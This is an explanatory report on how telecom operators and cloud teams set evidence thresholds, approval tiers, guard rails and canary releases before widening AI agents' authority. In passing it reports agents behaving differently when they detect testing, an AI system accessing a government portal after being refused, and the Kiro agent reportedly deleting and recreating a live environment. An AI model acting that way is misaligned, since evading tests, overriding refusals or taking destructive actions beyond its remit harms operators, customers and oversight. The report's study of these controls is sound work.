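With 473 trials and one failure allowed, the same good agent would pass 92% of the time. The number of trials needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit, according to *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The paper suggests adding trials only when early results leave a realistic chance of passing. The operator has to include the option of adding trials in the calculation beforehand. If it plans 299 trials but extends the test to 473 whenever it sees one failure, an agent with a 1% failure rate has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

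### How often a test gives the wrong answer

Many operators will want a threshold on the overall success rate, with some failures allowed. Suppose the test has 100 independent tasks and the pass mark is 95, so an agent can fail up to five. If its true failure rate is *f*, its chance of passing is the sum of the chances of zero to five failures:

P(pass) = Σ C(100, i) × f^i × (1 − f)^(100−i), for i = 0 to 5

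An agent with a true success rate of 93% would wrongly pass 29% of the time, and an agent with a true rate of 97% would fail 8% of the time. With three attempts on fresh tasks, the 93% agent would have a 64% chance of passing at least once. An operator that allows retests should therefore raise the pass mark for them.

A larger test reduces both errors. With 1,000 tasks and the same 95% pass mark, the weaker agent would pass less than 1% of the time, and the stronger one would fail less than 0.1% of the time. Raising the pass mark without adding tasks makes the weaker agent less likely to pass but the stronger one more likely to fail. Lonkar's rule requires the lower end of the margin of error to be above the threshold. At 95% confidence, an agent would need 99 successes out of 100, and the 97% agent would fail about four times in five.

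### Setting a threshold from costs

An operator can start with what it gains from a good change and loses from a bad one. Suppose that each successful change saves €10 of an engineer's time and each failed one costs €190 in repairs and compensation (both figures are invented). The agent breaks even when 10*s* = 190(1 − *s*), which gives *s* = 0.95. In general, with a saving *b* and a cost *c*:

required success rate = c / (b + c)

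If a failure cost €390, the required rate would rise to 97.5%.

This gives the true success rate that the operator needs. The pass mark on the test can be higher or lower, depending on the cost of each kind of wrong decision. At 10,000 changes a month, an agent with a 93% success rate loses the operator €40,000 a month, and one with a 97% success rate makes it €40,000 a month. Suppose half the agents tested are of each kind, and a wrongly rejected 97% agent passes a new test a month later, so the mistake costs €40,000. The cost of wrongly passing a 93% agent depends on how long the operator takes to notice. The table gives the average cost of wrong decisions per agent when each agent is tested on 100 tasks.

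| Pass mark | 93% agent passes | 97% agent fails | Cost if a false pass lasts one month | Cost if it lasts four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 44% | 3% | €9,500 | €36,200 |
| 95 | 29% | 8% | €7,400 | €24,900 |
| 96 | 16% | 18% | €6,900 | €16,700 |
| 97 | 7% | 35% | €8,500 | €13,000 |
| 98 | 3% | 58% | €12,100 | €13,700 |

The cheapest pass mark is 96 if the operator catches a bad agent within a month, and 97 if it takes four months. Good monitoring after release therefore allows a slightly lower pass mark. The operator could also decide whether a larger test is worthwhile by comparing its price with the cost of the errors it would prevent.

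The weak point of this calculation is its inputs, because an operator may have only a rough idea of how many bad agents it will see or what a failed change costs. But writing the estimates down lets the finance department or a regulator dispute a particular figure, which is harder when the operator gives only a threshold of "95%". Some harms, such as a blocked emergency call, don't belong in the calculation if the operator would not accept them in exchange for savings.

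### When trials are not independent

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the operator tests the radio agent on 30 sites, ten times each, and sees no failures. If repeated tests at a site always give the same result, the 300 trials provide only as much information as 30. They rule out failure rates above about 9.5%, whereas the formula for 300 independent trials would give 1%.

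Benchmark results can cluster strongly, with an agent passing some tasks consistently and failing others repeatedly. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5% success over three rounds. It passed 78.2% of the tasks in all three rounds, but would have passed only about 63% if its chance of success had been the same on every task. The 480 tasks in *NetConfArena* come from only 96 templates, with five versions of each, so they are weaker evidence than 480 unrelated tasks would be.

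Repeating a task is still useful for measuring pass^k, but the operator needs more sites to learn how the agent will do on new ones. When Li and colleagues calculated their margins of error, they treated all 20 attempts at a task as one unit. The operator could do the same with all the trials at a site, and count the site as a failure if any of them fails.

### When the test differs from live work

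Besides enough trials, Kaur requires that the test inputs represent those in live use and that success carry over to cases outside the test. If these conditions aren't met, running more trials makes the test score more precise but no better at predicting live performance.

The mix of test cases alone can greatly change an agent's score. In CTBench, the best agent diagnosed 65% of tasks with security and access faults, but only 7% of those with port or link state faults. At those rates, it would score about 51% on a network where three-quarters of the faults were security and access faults and the rest were port or link faults. With the proportions reversed, it would score about 22%. An operator should weight its test cases by how often each kind of fault occurs on its own network, or set a separate threshold for each kind.

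Every root-cause task in CTBench contains at least one fault, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an agent reports a fault in a healthy network. This omission is serious for an agent meant to watch a live network, where most checks should find nothing wrong. *Let AI Agents Translate Networks* found that, without the formal tool, its agents built on leading models reported a fault in almost every healthy network. An agent may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, which AI laboratories have had to consider in their own release decisions.

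### When some failures are worse than others

A success rate gives every failure equal weight. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, three models each passed 451 of 555 tasks, but only 34 tasks were failed by all three, while 181 were failed by at least one. An operator that chose among them by success rate alone could pick the model whose failures matter most.

In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) separately measured how much of a network's broken behaviour an agent repaired and how much healthy behaviour it broke. When they gave an agent using GPT-5 mini a verification tool to check its work, its repair score fell from 45.2% to 40.8%, but the damage fell from 4.4% to 1.3%. The share of behaviour it left broken rose from 50.4% to 57.9%. On these figures, the agent with the tool is better only for an operator that considers breaking something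 more than about 2.4 times as bad as leaving something broken. GPT-5 mini is a small, older model, but the trade-off could arise with any agent.

Tests can easily miss this kind of damage. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass all their checks while breaking connections outside the task, because they tested for unwanted effects only where the instructions explicitly prohibited them. The operator's own test should check the services the agent was supposed to leave alone.

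For the radio agent, the operator could accept slow downloads after up to 5% of changes and set a separate limit of 0.1% for changes that cut off emergency calls. The stricter limit needs 2,995 clean trials. An emulator might run those in a few days, but a 20-site canary with one change per site each night would take 150 nights.

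## How network operators widen an agent's authority step by step

An operator that cannot run thousands of trials before release can start the radio agent with little authority and give it more as evidence accumulates. A canary release expands the part of the network where the agent works, and operators also expand what it may do without human approval. The agent might at first only suggest antenna tilt changes, later make small ones itself, and eventually coordinate with agents in other parts of the network. The industry has a common scale for these steps, but operators have published much less about how well an agent must perform before it moves to the next one.

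### Autonomy levels from 0 to 5

TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and their suppliers, grades network autonomy on a six-level scale. In a closed loop, software measures the network, changes it and checks the result without a person acting between those steps.

| Level | Name | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | Helps people monitor the network, while they do the work |
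| 1 | Assisted | Carries out repetitive tasks that people have set up |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | Runs closed loops for some equipment under certain conditions |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Senses changes and adjusts the network within some domains |
| 4 | High autonomy | Predicts, decides and acts across domains |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Does so for every service, through its whole life |

Many operators are now aiming for Level 4. *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (Sharma, 2026) describes the step up from Level 3 as a move from human approval to autonomy with guard rails. In Ericsson's *Industry perspective*, a 2026 paper written with the Australian operator Telstra, engineers at Level 4 still state the outcome they want (an "intent"), set constraints and oversee the results, while the software works out the changes and makes them.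 An intent for the radio agent might be to keep dropped calls below 0.5% while using as little power as possible. The head of network operations would still choose the 0.5% limit but would no longer see each tilt change.

The levels describe how people and software divide the work. Software that makes every decision can still make bad ones, so an operator needs a separate measure of performance before it moves up a level. An operator can also be at different levels for different tasks. Roberto Kung of Sofrecom, Orange's consulting subsidiary, told an industry event in 2025 that "we don't want to be Level 4 everywhere" and wanted a business case before moving to that level, according to TelcoTitans' *Pragmatic Orange picks its way towards ‘high-value’ network autonomy*.

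NGMN, an alliance led by mobile operators, published a paper in August 2026 on using AI agents to reach Level 4 autonomy. According to Telecompaper's *NGMN outlines agentic AI roadmap towards Level 4 autonomy in mobile networks*, the paper provides a framework for choosing components, compares open-source systems and standards, and discusses safety.

### Orange

Philippe Ensarguet, a vice president at the French operator Orange, describes four stages, as Tomás (2026) reports in *Prioritise AI outcomes over agent numbers, says Orange*. AI first assists people, then acts under supervision, then acts alone within limits, and finally coordinates work across domains. At the first stage, the radio agent might explain why calls are dropping. At the second, it would propose a new tilt for an engineer to approve, and at the third, it would make changes of up to one degree itself. Ensarguet says operators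 must earn trust and prove business value at each step before moving on, according to RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026).

Ensarguet would measure how many incidents the operator resolves faster, how much disruption customers experience and how long engineers spend coordinating by hand. He would set up the measurements before deployment, and wants evidence that the AI changed a decision, that the decision improved the network and that the improvement was worth money. But he gives no target values for these measures. An agent that resolved incidents one second faster would satisfy the first, so someone at Orange still has to judge when an agent has earned enough trust.

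Miguel Alvarez, AI chief at Orange Business, comes closer to giving a numerical threshold. In an April 2026 interview reported in Blackman's *We have some muscle*, he says people will stay involved in configuration changes until AI reaches "telco-grade reliability". Orange's network runs 99.999% of the time, and Alvarez considers 99 successes out of 100 too few. For now, agents do some of the investigation, so work that might take an expert 30 minutes takes a few minutes.

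The success rate an agent needs to meet a network availability target depends on how often it acts and how long its failures last. Availability of 99.999% allows about 5.3 minutes of downtime a year. If the radio agent changed a site's settings every night, and each failed change took the site down for ten minutes, it could fail only about once every two years, even if it could use the whole allowance. That means a success rate of 99.86%. If the operator could reverse every failure within a minute, 98.6% would be enough. Orange would have to settle how often its agents act and how long their failures last before "telco-grade" could serve as a threshold.

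### Telstra and Ericsson

Telstra and Ericsson began working together on autonomous networks in 2025, with a laboratory for experiments and what Ericsson calls "Proof Points" to validate the results. Their design relies on a "knowledge plane", a store of information about how the parts of a network depend on each other and which rules apply. TM Forum's *Telstra and Ericsson turn information into knowledge*, a sponsored article, gives an example. A broadcaster at a stadium asks for a faster uplink on a 5G network where emergency services have priority. The knowledge plane records that the broadcaster would accept HD pictures instead of 4K, so an agent can propose that compromise.

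Telstra and Ericsson's checklist for a well-formed intent includes whether the intent's thresholds are "explicit, realistic, and enforceable". These thresholds are service targets for the agent, such as a maximum delay. They don't specify how reliably the agent must meet them before the operator lets it manage something else. An operator could add that requirement, for example by requiring the agent to keep delay within the limit in 99.9% of hours for three months.

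In March 2026, Telstra (2026) announced that an AI system had detected an unplanned outage in a live cloud environment that runs network software and moved the affected applications to healthy hardware. This took minutes instead of hours. The announcement describes one success and gives no pass mark. By the formula for clean trials, one success rules out only failure rates above 95%, so the demonstration shows that the system can work but gives almost no evidence of how often it will.

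### Rakuten Mobile and NBN Co

Soldani and colleagues report that an outside assessment by TM Forum supports Level 4 for one task at Rakuten Mobile, saving energy in the radio network. Rakuten and its partners estimated in February 2026 that the system saves about 20% of the radio network's energy, though Soldani and colleagues note that nobody has measured this independently. For another task, allocating computing resources, a language model makes recommendations and people remain in charge.

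An outside assessor is harder to sway than the team that built the system, but the rating covers how autonomously the software works, and the energy estimate covers the operator's gain. A customer would also want to know how far data rates may fall, or dropped calls rise, before Rakuten stops the software from switching equipment off.

In June 2026, TM Forum gave Australia's NBN Co a similarly narrow rating. According to Ericsson (2026), which supplied the software, the Level 4 validation applies to a single service on NBN Co's fixed wireless network, which covers 800,000 homes and businesses. The software manages data speeds during atmospheric ducting, when weather carries radio signals much further than usual and causes interference. The rating is not evidence that the same software can be trusted with a different task.

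### From trust to proof

In September 2026, TM Forum urged operators to limit agents' authority and verify their actions, as Daws (2026) reports in *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*. In *Autonomous networks are one thing*, Pearce (2026) asks how much autonomy is safe if an operator cannot prove what an agent did, why, and whether it stayed within its limits. He mentions an AI system that accessed an Australian government portal after being refused.

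An agent can obey its limits and still perform badly. An operator might confirm from a log that the radio agent never moved an antenna by more than one degree, even though half its changes made coverage worse. The operator also needs the log's record of each decision and its result to calculate a success rate.

### Different checks for different actions

An operator can widen an agent's authority for some actions and not others. Sharma, who works for Ericsson, proposed a way to do this in July 2026. Before an agent's decision takes effect, software scores it on six dimensions, multiplies each score *d* by a weight *w*, and adds the results:

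S = Σ wᵢ × dᵢ

With Sharma's default values, a decision that scores below 5 goes ahead and the software logs it. At 5 or above, the software also checks that the change is within set bounds, such as a permitted range of transmit power. At 9 or above, a separate validator, which can be another AI model or a set of rules, must agree. At 13 or above, two of three validators must agree, or all three if the decision affects a slice (a reserved share of the network) for emergency services. Operators can change the weights and the cut-offs.

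The table gives scores for two decisions. The first is a one-degree tilt change by the radio agent at a site that provides ordinary mobile broadband. The second is Sharma's own example of a dangerous decision, in which an energy-saving agent proposes to switch off a cell that has no traffic but is the only one providing emergency coverage in its area.

| Dimension and range | Weight | Tilt change | Switching off the cell |
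|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the network it affects (1–4) | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Type of action (0–4) | 1.0 | 1 | 3 |
| Most critical service affected (1–4) | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Agent's autonomy (0–2) | 1.0 | 2 | 2 |
| Difficulty of reversing it (0–2) | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pattern of recent decisions (0–2) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 7 | 13 |

The tilt change scores 7, so the agent can make it once the software has checked the bounds. If the agent had tilted the same antenna the other way shortly before, the pattern score would rise to 2 and the total to 10. A validator would then have to approve the change, which could stop an agent that keeps reversing its own changes.

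The proposal to switch off the cell scores 13 and goes to three validators. One approves it because the cell has no traffic. The second objects because no other cell provides emergency coverage, and the third objects because the area would fall below its guaranteed minimum. All three must approve, so the software blocks the proposal and notifies the operator.

This decision only just reaches the top category. If the software had rated it as immediately reversible, the total would have been 12 and one validator would have been enough. If that validator had been the one that looked only at traffic, the area would have lost its emergency coverage. Sharma acknowledges that small changes in the weights can move a decision to another category, and recommends logging the scores for a while before enforcing them.

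Nobody has yet tested the scheme on a network. If validators fail to respond, a decision in the top category can fall back to a single validator, so a fault in the checking software can weaken the check on the most dangerous decisions. The scheme's check for conflicts between agents does not yet cover interference between neighbouring cells, which is a serious gap for the radio agent. Even the strictest check uses only software unless something goes wrong, so an operator that wants an engineer to approve critical changes would have to add that step.

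Sharma intends these checks to supplement pre-release testing. An operator could also use the same categories to set the requirements for that testing. It might ask for 299 clean trials before letting the radio agent make changes that need only a bounds check, and 2,995 before letting it make changes that need a validator.

### Testing a change in a digital twin

An operator can also check a proposed change on a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network. In *Digital Twins for Augmented Network Operations* (2025), Orange researchers Bolle, Coupaye and Raïpin-Parvedy use a definition in which the copy is "synchronized at a specified frequency and fidelity". The frequency and fidelity both affect how far the operator can trust the result.

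To test a tilt change, the operator first updates the twin with the network's current settings, traffic and faults. It applies the new tilt in the twin and simulates a period such as the next evening's busy hours. It compares the predicted dropped-call rate with the limit, both at the site and at all the neighbours the change could affect. Slides from the MODELSWARD (2026) conference call the reach of a change its "impact radius". If the prediction is within the limit, the change can go ahead on the real antenna, and the operator can later compare the prediction with what happened.

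Suppose the limit is a rise of 0.05 percentage points in dropped calls, and the twin predicts 0.03. If real results are normally distributed around the twin's predictions with a standard deviation of 0.02 points, the change has about a 16% chance of exceeding the limit. To reduce that chance to 5%, the operator should approve only changes with a predicted rise of at most:

0.05 − 1.645 × 0.02 ≈ 0.017 points

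This margin protects against random errors but not against a consistent one. If the twin also underestimates every rise by 0.02 points, perhaps because it lacks a new building, a change at the stricter limit has about a 26% chance of exceeding 0.05. A twin that overestimates harm blocks useful changes.

An out-of-date twin can be worse. If the operator updates it each night and a neighbouring site fails at noon, the twin may indicate that it is safe to switch off a cell that has just become the only one in its area. Searching for good settings in the twin also makes its errors more harmful. An agent that tries 1,000 settings and picks the best will tend to pick one whose performance the twin overestimates, so the operator should expect the real result to be worse than predicted.

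The operator can set a threshold for the twin too. It could compare the twin's predictions with live results every week and return approval to engineers whenever the average error exceeds a preset limit.

### Two IETF drafts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops technical standards for the internet. Two 2026 documents submitted to it deal with AI agents in network management. Both are individual drafts, which anyone may submit, and neither is an IETF standard.

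*Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Pai, 2026) proposes rules for agents that repair faults on routers and similar devices. The draft, dated March, has expired. Smith and Pai want agents to start with live repairs switched off and dry-run mode switched on, so an operator has to change both settings before an agent can act. The operator also sets the highest level of risk the agent may take alone, which is "medium" by default. A person must approve anything above that level.

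An agent may take five actions an hour by default, and operators should not allow more than 20. It must save the previous state before each action, check the result afterwards and reverse the change if the problem has not improved. If it cannot reach a person, it may only monitor. These rules limit how much damage an inaccurate agent can do, but Smith and Pai set no success rate that an agent must reach before the operator switches on live repairs. They ask the operator to review the rules before the first deployment and after any significant change, such as a new AI model.

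Their risk levels depend on the type of action. Switching a network connection off and on counts as medium risk whether the connection serves a warehouse or a hospital, because the disruption is temporary. Sharma's scores would differ between the two if the operator had classed the hospital's service as more critical.

Wu (2026), in *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks*, describes gaps that future standards might fill. The July draft lists testing before deployment as one phase of an agent's life. It also recommends involving people at "quality gates", checkpoints where work must be good enough to continue, because they can see a complete plan and its risks there. But developers build these gates differently in each software framework, and there is no standard way to record the score or the reason for a decision. An operator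 with agents from several suppliers would find it hard to compare their results or audit them in one place.

Wu also describes systems that give each agent a trust score, which rises when the agent follows policy, falls quickly when it doesn't, and determines what it may access. This would turn earned trust into a measured threshold. However, an agent that follows policy but has poor judgement could gain authority automatically. Gradual decline in an agent's performance is also hard to catch because it seldom produces a clear failure.

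### The cases for speed and for caution

Telstra and Ericsson argue that caution also causes problems. They attribute about 80% of major outages to changes made by people, and say that operators respond by changing as little as possible. Operators then buy spare capacity, keep obsolete settings and send changes through slow approval boards, a pattern they call the "fragility trap". Ericsson sells software meant to solve this problem. The 80% figure does not show that agents would do better, because people still design most changes and would account for most outages caused by changes even if they rarely made mistakes. A fair comparison would need outages per thousand changes for both people and agents.

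The argument for speed is stronger when service has already failed. Suppose engineers take 120 minutes to repair an outage, and an agent takes 5. If the agent fails, engineers need 180 minutes in total because they also have to undo its work. These figures are invented, but they fit the earlier formula for a required success rate, with a saving of 115 minutes and a cost of 60:

60 / (115 + 60) ≈ 34%

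An agent that succeeded only 40% of the time would therefore shorten the average outage. A threshold of 95% would keep this helpful agent out, though it might suit routine tuning of a working network. Smith and Pai, by contrast, assume that a missed repair generally does less harm than a wrong one, and want an uncertain agent to do nothing. They would be right wherever the damage from a failed repair could spread to services that were still working.

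Orange's caution comes partly from its own trials. In TM Forum's *Why Orange is treading carefully with agentic AI*, Ensarguet describes an agent that investigated a customer's poor connection. It asked for the phone number, found the customer's cell through the core network, checked the radio equipment and traced the fault to a transport link. Ensarguet was impressed, but pointed out that an attacker could also use an agent with this much access to get into the core of the network. He described the move from trials to production as "still quite a long journey", and said that predictable, structured tasks don't need agents.

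Alvarez worries that pressure to move quickly creates systemic risk. Using the same agent in every region could create such a risk because its copies can all make the same mistake on the same night, while engineers in different regions tend to make different mistakes. An operator that lets an agent repair outages without approval could still limit it to one region at a time.

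## How cloud software teams combine a test gate with a gradual release

Telecom operators have published few of the pass marks they use for agents. Cloud companies publish more about procedure, partly because they sell the tools for it. AWS recommends a set of practices for AI agents, each with its own code, that cover the process from test score to full use. Many of the steps name an AWS product, and AWS offers no evidence that teams that follow them have fewer failures.

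A hypothetical cloud agent looks after the servers behind an online service. It adds memory to busy programs, moves programs to new machines, and changes which programs may read a file store. At full use, it makes 20,000 such changes a day.

### From a test score to an automatic rollback

Software teams often automate how they build, test and release each change, a practice known as CI/CD. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* adapts it to agents, mainly by adding a score for the agent's behaviour. The pipeline takes in everything that shapes that behaviour, including the agent's code, prompts and settings. It packages the new version, runs ordinary software tests, scores the agent's behaviour, scans for security weaknesses and then deploys.

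AWS calls for explicit thresholds on how accurately the agent completes tasks, how often it picks the right tool and how often it makes things up. A version that misses any threshold goes no further. AWS gives no values, but suggests starting from the current version's level and tightening the thresholds as the agent builds a good record. This is practical, but a threshold based on a mediocre agent will let through another mediocre agent, and a first version has no earlier version to compare with. A team could instead base its thresholds on what a failed change would cost.

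In *From AI agent prototype to product*, AWS engineer Karakus describes how one team scores an agent that investigates faults in cloud software. The engineers build a working application and break it, for example by removing a program's permission to write to a file store. The agent passes if it finds the cause by sound reasoning and gives the right evidence. A second AI model compares the agent's answer with the expected one, because the wording differs each time.

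Results also differ between runs of the same scenario. When the engineers ran one scenario seven times, part of the agent found four of the six relevant clues on the first run and five on the last. With a threshold of five, the same software would have failed on the first run and passed on the last. The team also uses the term pass^k for the share of *k* attempts that succeed, so one success in three scores 0.33. Under the original definition from *τ-bench*, the same result gives a pass^3 of zero, so a team that adopts another team's threshold should also use its formula.

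People review a new version only after it passes the automated tests. This saves reviewers time and prevents anyone from persuading an approval meeting to accept a version that failed. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends giving the approved version 5–10% of traffic at first and widening the release only while the measurements stay within their thresholds. If a measurement crosses its threshold, an alarm starts the rollback, which should take less than five minutes. The rollback restores a version that the team has marked as known to be good, because the version just before the new one may be only an hour old and have faults of its own.

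Five minutes is fast, but at full use the cloud agent would make about 70 more changes in that time. The team also has to reverse the agent's server changes separately, as with the radio agent's antenna tilts.

Automatic rollback depends on an alarm going off. AWS's *AGENTPERF01-BP01 Define performance-aligned success criteria for agent workloads* says a criterion should name the signal, the threshold, the share of cases that must meet it, the period and the business outcome it protects. It gives 99.5% of requests as one example of a required share. Applied to the cloud agent's changes, 99.5% would allow 100 bad ones a day. If one change in 5,000 did serious harm, there would be four such changes a day, and those four alone would never set off an alarm based on that threshold. Serious harm needs its own alarm, which should probably go off at the first case.

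### Who approves what

In AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* ("SME" stands for subject-matter expert), every change first goes through the automated tests, and the approval it then needs depends on its risk.

| Tier | Examples | Approval after the automated tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low risk | Small changes to a prompt's wording or to logging | None |
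| 2, medium risk | A new tool connection, a restructured prompt, different model parameters | Another member of the team |
| 3, high risk | More autonomy, a new category of tool, a new model, changed guardrails | Several people, including a technical lead and a business owner |

The tiers are meant to solve two problems. People look for ways around the process when every change needs a signature, but if no signatures are required, a dangerous change gets the same treatment as a spelling correction. Under AWS's plan, if an approver doesn't reply, a low-risk change can go ahead automatically, while a riskier one passes to a backup approver.

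Deciding which tier a change belongs to is the hard part. AWS warns against treating prompt changes as harmless just because they involve no code. Cutting "after asking" from "delete unused files after asking" is a small edit, but it gives the agent more autonomy and so belongs in Tier 3. Teams should classify a change by what it lets the agent do, and use the higher tier when they can't tell.

AWS says little about why more autonomy needs two kinds of approver, but an example makes the reason fairly clear. Suppose engineers review the cloud agent's 1,000 riskiest proposals each day. The agent gets 2% of them wrong, which is 20 mistakes, and the engineers catch 18, so two bad changes a day reach the servers. If the company drops the review, all 20 will. The agent's accuracy hasn't changed, so it would get the same score in every automated test, and the gate would not detect the tenfold increase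 in bad changes reaching the servers.

Someone therefore has to assess what the score leaves out. The technical lead can judge whether the 2% figure is sound, whether the agent has more permissions than it needs and whether the rollback works. The business owner can judge whether saving the engineers' time is worth 18 more bad changes a day, and has to answer to the customers affected. Neither could easily do the other's part, but both may want the release to go ahead, and AWS does not require either to come from outside the project.

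### Writing the threshold down first

AWS counts approval without stated criteria as a common mistake, because approvers will then reach different decisions on the same evidence. Stating the criteria late is nearly as bad. Rasa, which sells software for building conversational agents, advises in its guide *AI agent release criteria* that the person who understands the consequences of a wrong outcome should set the criteria before looking at the new version's results.

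Karakus's team sets the baseline version, test scenarios, number of runs and measurements before it changes anything, and rejects a change that doesn't affect the measurements as expected. It does this partly to guard against confirmation bias, in which developers read an ambiguous result as a good one, and the sunk cost fallacy, in which they accept a change because they have spent weeks on it.

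There is also a statistical reason, which applies even to honest teams. With a pass mark of 95 out of 100, the 93% agent in the earlier example had a 29% chance of passing. If the team would also accept 93 or 94 as "close enough", the chance rises to 60%. The real pass mark is then 93, which nobody decided was acceptable. Choosing the measurement after seeing the results is as harmful. If a bad agent has a 10% chance of passing on each of five unrelated measurements, and the team chooses which one counts after seeing all five, the agent has a 41% chance of passing.

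Rasa uses a fictional example to show how people may be tempted to reinterpret a result when it is scored as a percentage. A travel assistant completes 45 of 50 tasks, or 90%. In two of the failures a booking service timed out, in two the assistant cited the wrong policy, and in one it never established the customer's identity, which could expose private information. A team eager to release might call that last case "out of scope", which would raise the score to 45 of 49, or about 92%. Rasa would allow this only if the released product also makes that task unavailable.

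Thresholds sometimes need to change. If a reviewer finds an error in the answer key, for instance, the team should correct it and rescore every version, including those that passed. AWS recommends regular reviews that tighten targets the agent always beats and relax those that are "blocking legitimate improvements". Relaxing targets is risky, because a team whose release has just failed will usually think its improvement was legitimate. Holding these reviews on dates set in advance would be safer than holding them right after a failure.

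Rasa treats changing a threshold after a failure as a new product decision that belongs in the release record. That record should already contain the versions of the agent and the test data, the agreed criteria, the raw counts, the failed examples and the name of the person who can pause the release. If the cloud agent scores 93 against a pass mark of 95, the record should show that this version failed. If the business owner later decides that 92 is enough, a second entry should give both marks, the date, the reason, who made the decision and what result they had seen, and the first entry should stay unchanged. The team should then test the agent against the new mark on fresh cases, because the old ones prompted the change.

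### What a canary finds and what it limits

Suppose one in 5,000 of the cloud agent's changes is harmful, and nobody knows this. The chance that *n* independent changes include a harmful one is 1 minus the chance that none is harmful, or 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^n. A gate of 299 trials has about a 6% chance of including a harmful change. A canary with 1% of the work makes 200 changes a day, or 1,400 a week.

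| Stage | Changes | Chance of at least one harmful change | Average number of harmful changes to the live service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate of 299 trials | 299 | 6% | 0 |
| 1% canary for a day | 200 | 4% | 0.04 |
| 1% canary for a week | 1,400 | 24% | 0.28 |
| 5% canary for a week | 7,000 | 75% | 1.4 |
| 10% canary for a week | 14,000 | 94% | 2.8 |
| Full use for a week | 140,000 | Almost 100% | 28 |

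The averages assume that nobody stops the agent partway through. About three times in four, the team would see no harmful changes in a week at 1% and would widen the release, after which the agent would make four harmful changes a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault before widening the release, the team would have to run the 1% canary for 75 days. At AWS's 5–10%, it would find the fault much sooner but expose more customers to it.

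A canary therefore slows discovery exactly as much as it slows harm. The first harmful change comes after 5,000 changes on average, which takes 25 days at 1% use and six hours at full use. The canary limits the damage done before someone notices. If engineers take three days to trace a customer's complaint to the agent, they can expect 12 more harmful changes in that time at full use and 0.12 at 1%.

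The advantage is greatest for common faults that the gate missed because the test environment differed from the live one. If one change in 50 were harmful on live servers, the canary would have a 98% chance of revealing the fault on the first day. It would cause about four harmful changes that day, compared with 400 under full use. Google gives a similar example, in which a release that fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic raises the whole service's error rate to just 1%. But an engineer watching the whole service might not notice 1%, so the team has to measure the canary and the rest separately.

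Spotify, which also sells release software, describes similar limits in *What is a Canary Release?* It typically keeps a canary at 1% or less for a few hours to a day and looks only for severe problems that appear quickly, such as crashes and error spikes. It leaves subtler comparisons to later stages at 10% and 50%. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports an estimate from the navigation app Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users notice. This is a company's estimate about ordinary software releases, and other checks would still have to catch the remaining three-quarters.

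Telling the new version from the old one is harder still if both make mistakes. Suppose the old version makes one harmful change in 10,000 and the new version makes two. Over 100,000 canary changes, the team should expect 10 harmful changes at the old rate and 20 at the new rate. If the team rejects any new version that makes 16 or more, it will catch one with the higher rate 84% of the time and wrongly reject one that is as good as the old version about 5% of the time. At 200 changes a day, the canary would take 500 days.

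### Harm that spreads or comes late

The calculation relies on two assumptions that may not hold for an agent: that 1% of the changes can do only 1% of the damage, and that the damage shows while the canary is running.

Suppose that on the 3rd, during a one-week canary, the cloud agent removes a permission that only the month-end billing program uses. Nothing fails during the canary, and the agent goes into full use on the 8th. By the time the billing program fails on the 31st, the agent has made about 90 more harmful changes. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one unit of the work it affects takes, which here is a month. It also advises against testing only at quiet times, because some faults appear only under heavy load.

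Harm that spreads from the canary to the rest of the service can make the comparison between them unreliable, as it can between neighbouring radio sites. If the agent slows down a database that both share, both get worse together, so Google recommends also checking each against a fixed target. If the agent deletes the shared database, the canary does not contain the damage. A team can guard against this by limiting what each change may touch as well as how many changes the agent makes, much as European law requires trading firms to cap a new algorithm's orders.

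### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, AWS had an outage in which an AI agent reportedly deleted something it should not have. AWS's account of the outage differs from the press account.

According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times about a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

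Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any tool or a manual action could have led to the same result. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh reported for Reuters that a spokesperson confirmed the outage and called it brief. The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that the second incident had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

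The account that blames the AI and the one that blames the user both point to the same missing checks, so the choice between them matters less. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* cites Amazon's statement that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and the Financial Times's report that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as their users and did not require the second person's approval that engineers normally need. Narrower permissions might have prevented the deletion, and a second engineer might have refused it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

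A stricter test threshold probably would not have helped, because an agent can pass hundreds of coding tasks and still make one bad choice, and one deletion was enough to cause the damage. A canary release that limited the agent to 1% of its usual work would not have made that deletion any smaller, although the division of AWS into regions seems to have contained the damage.

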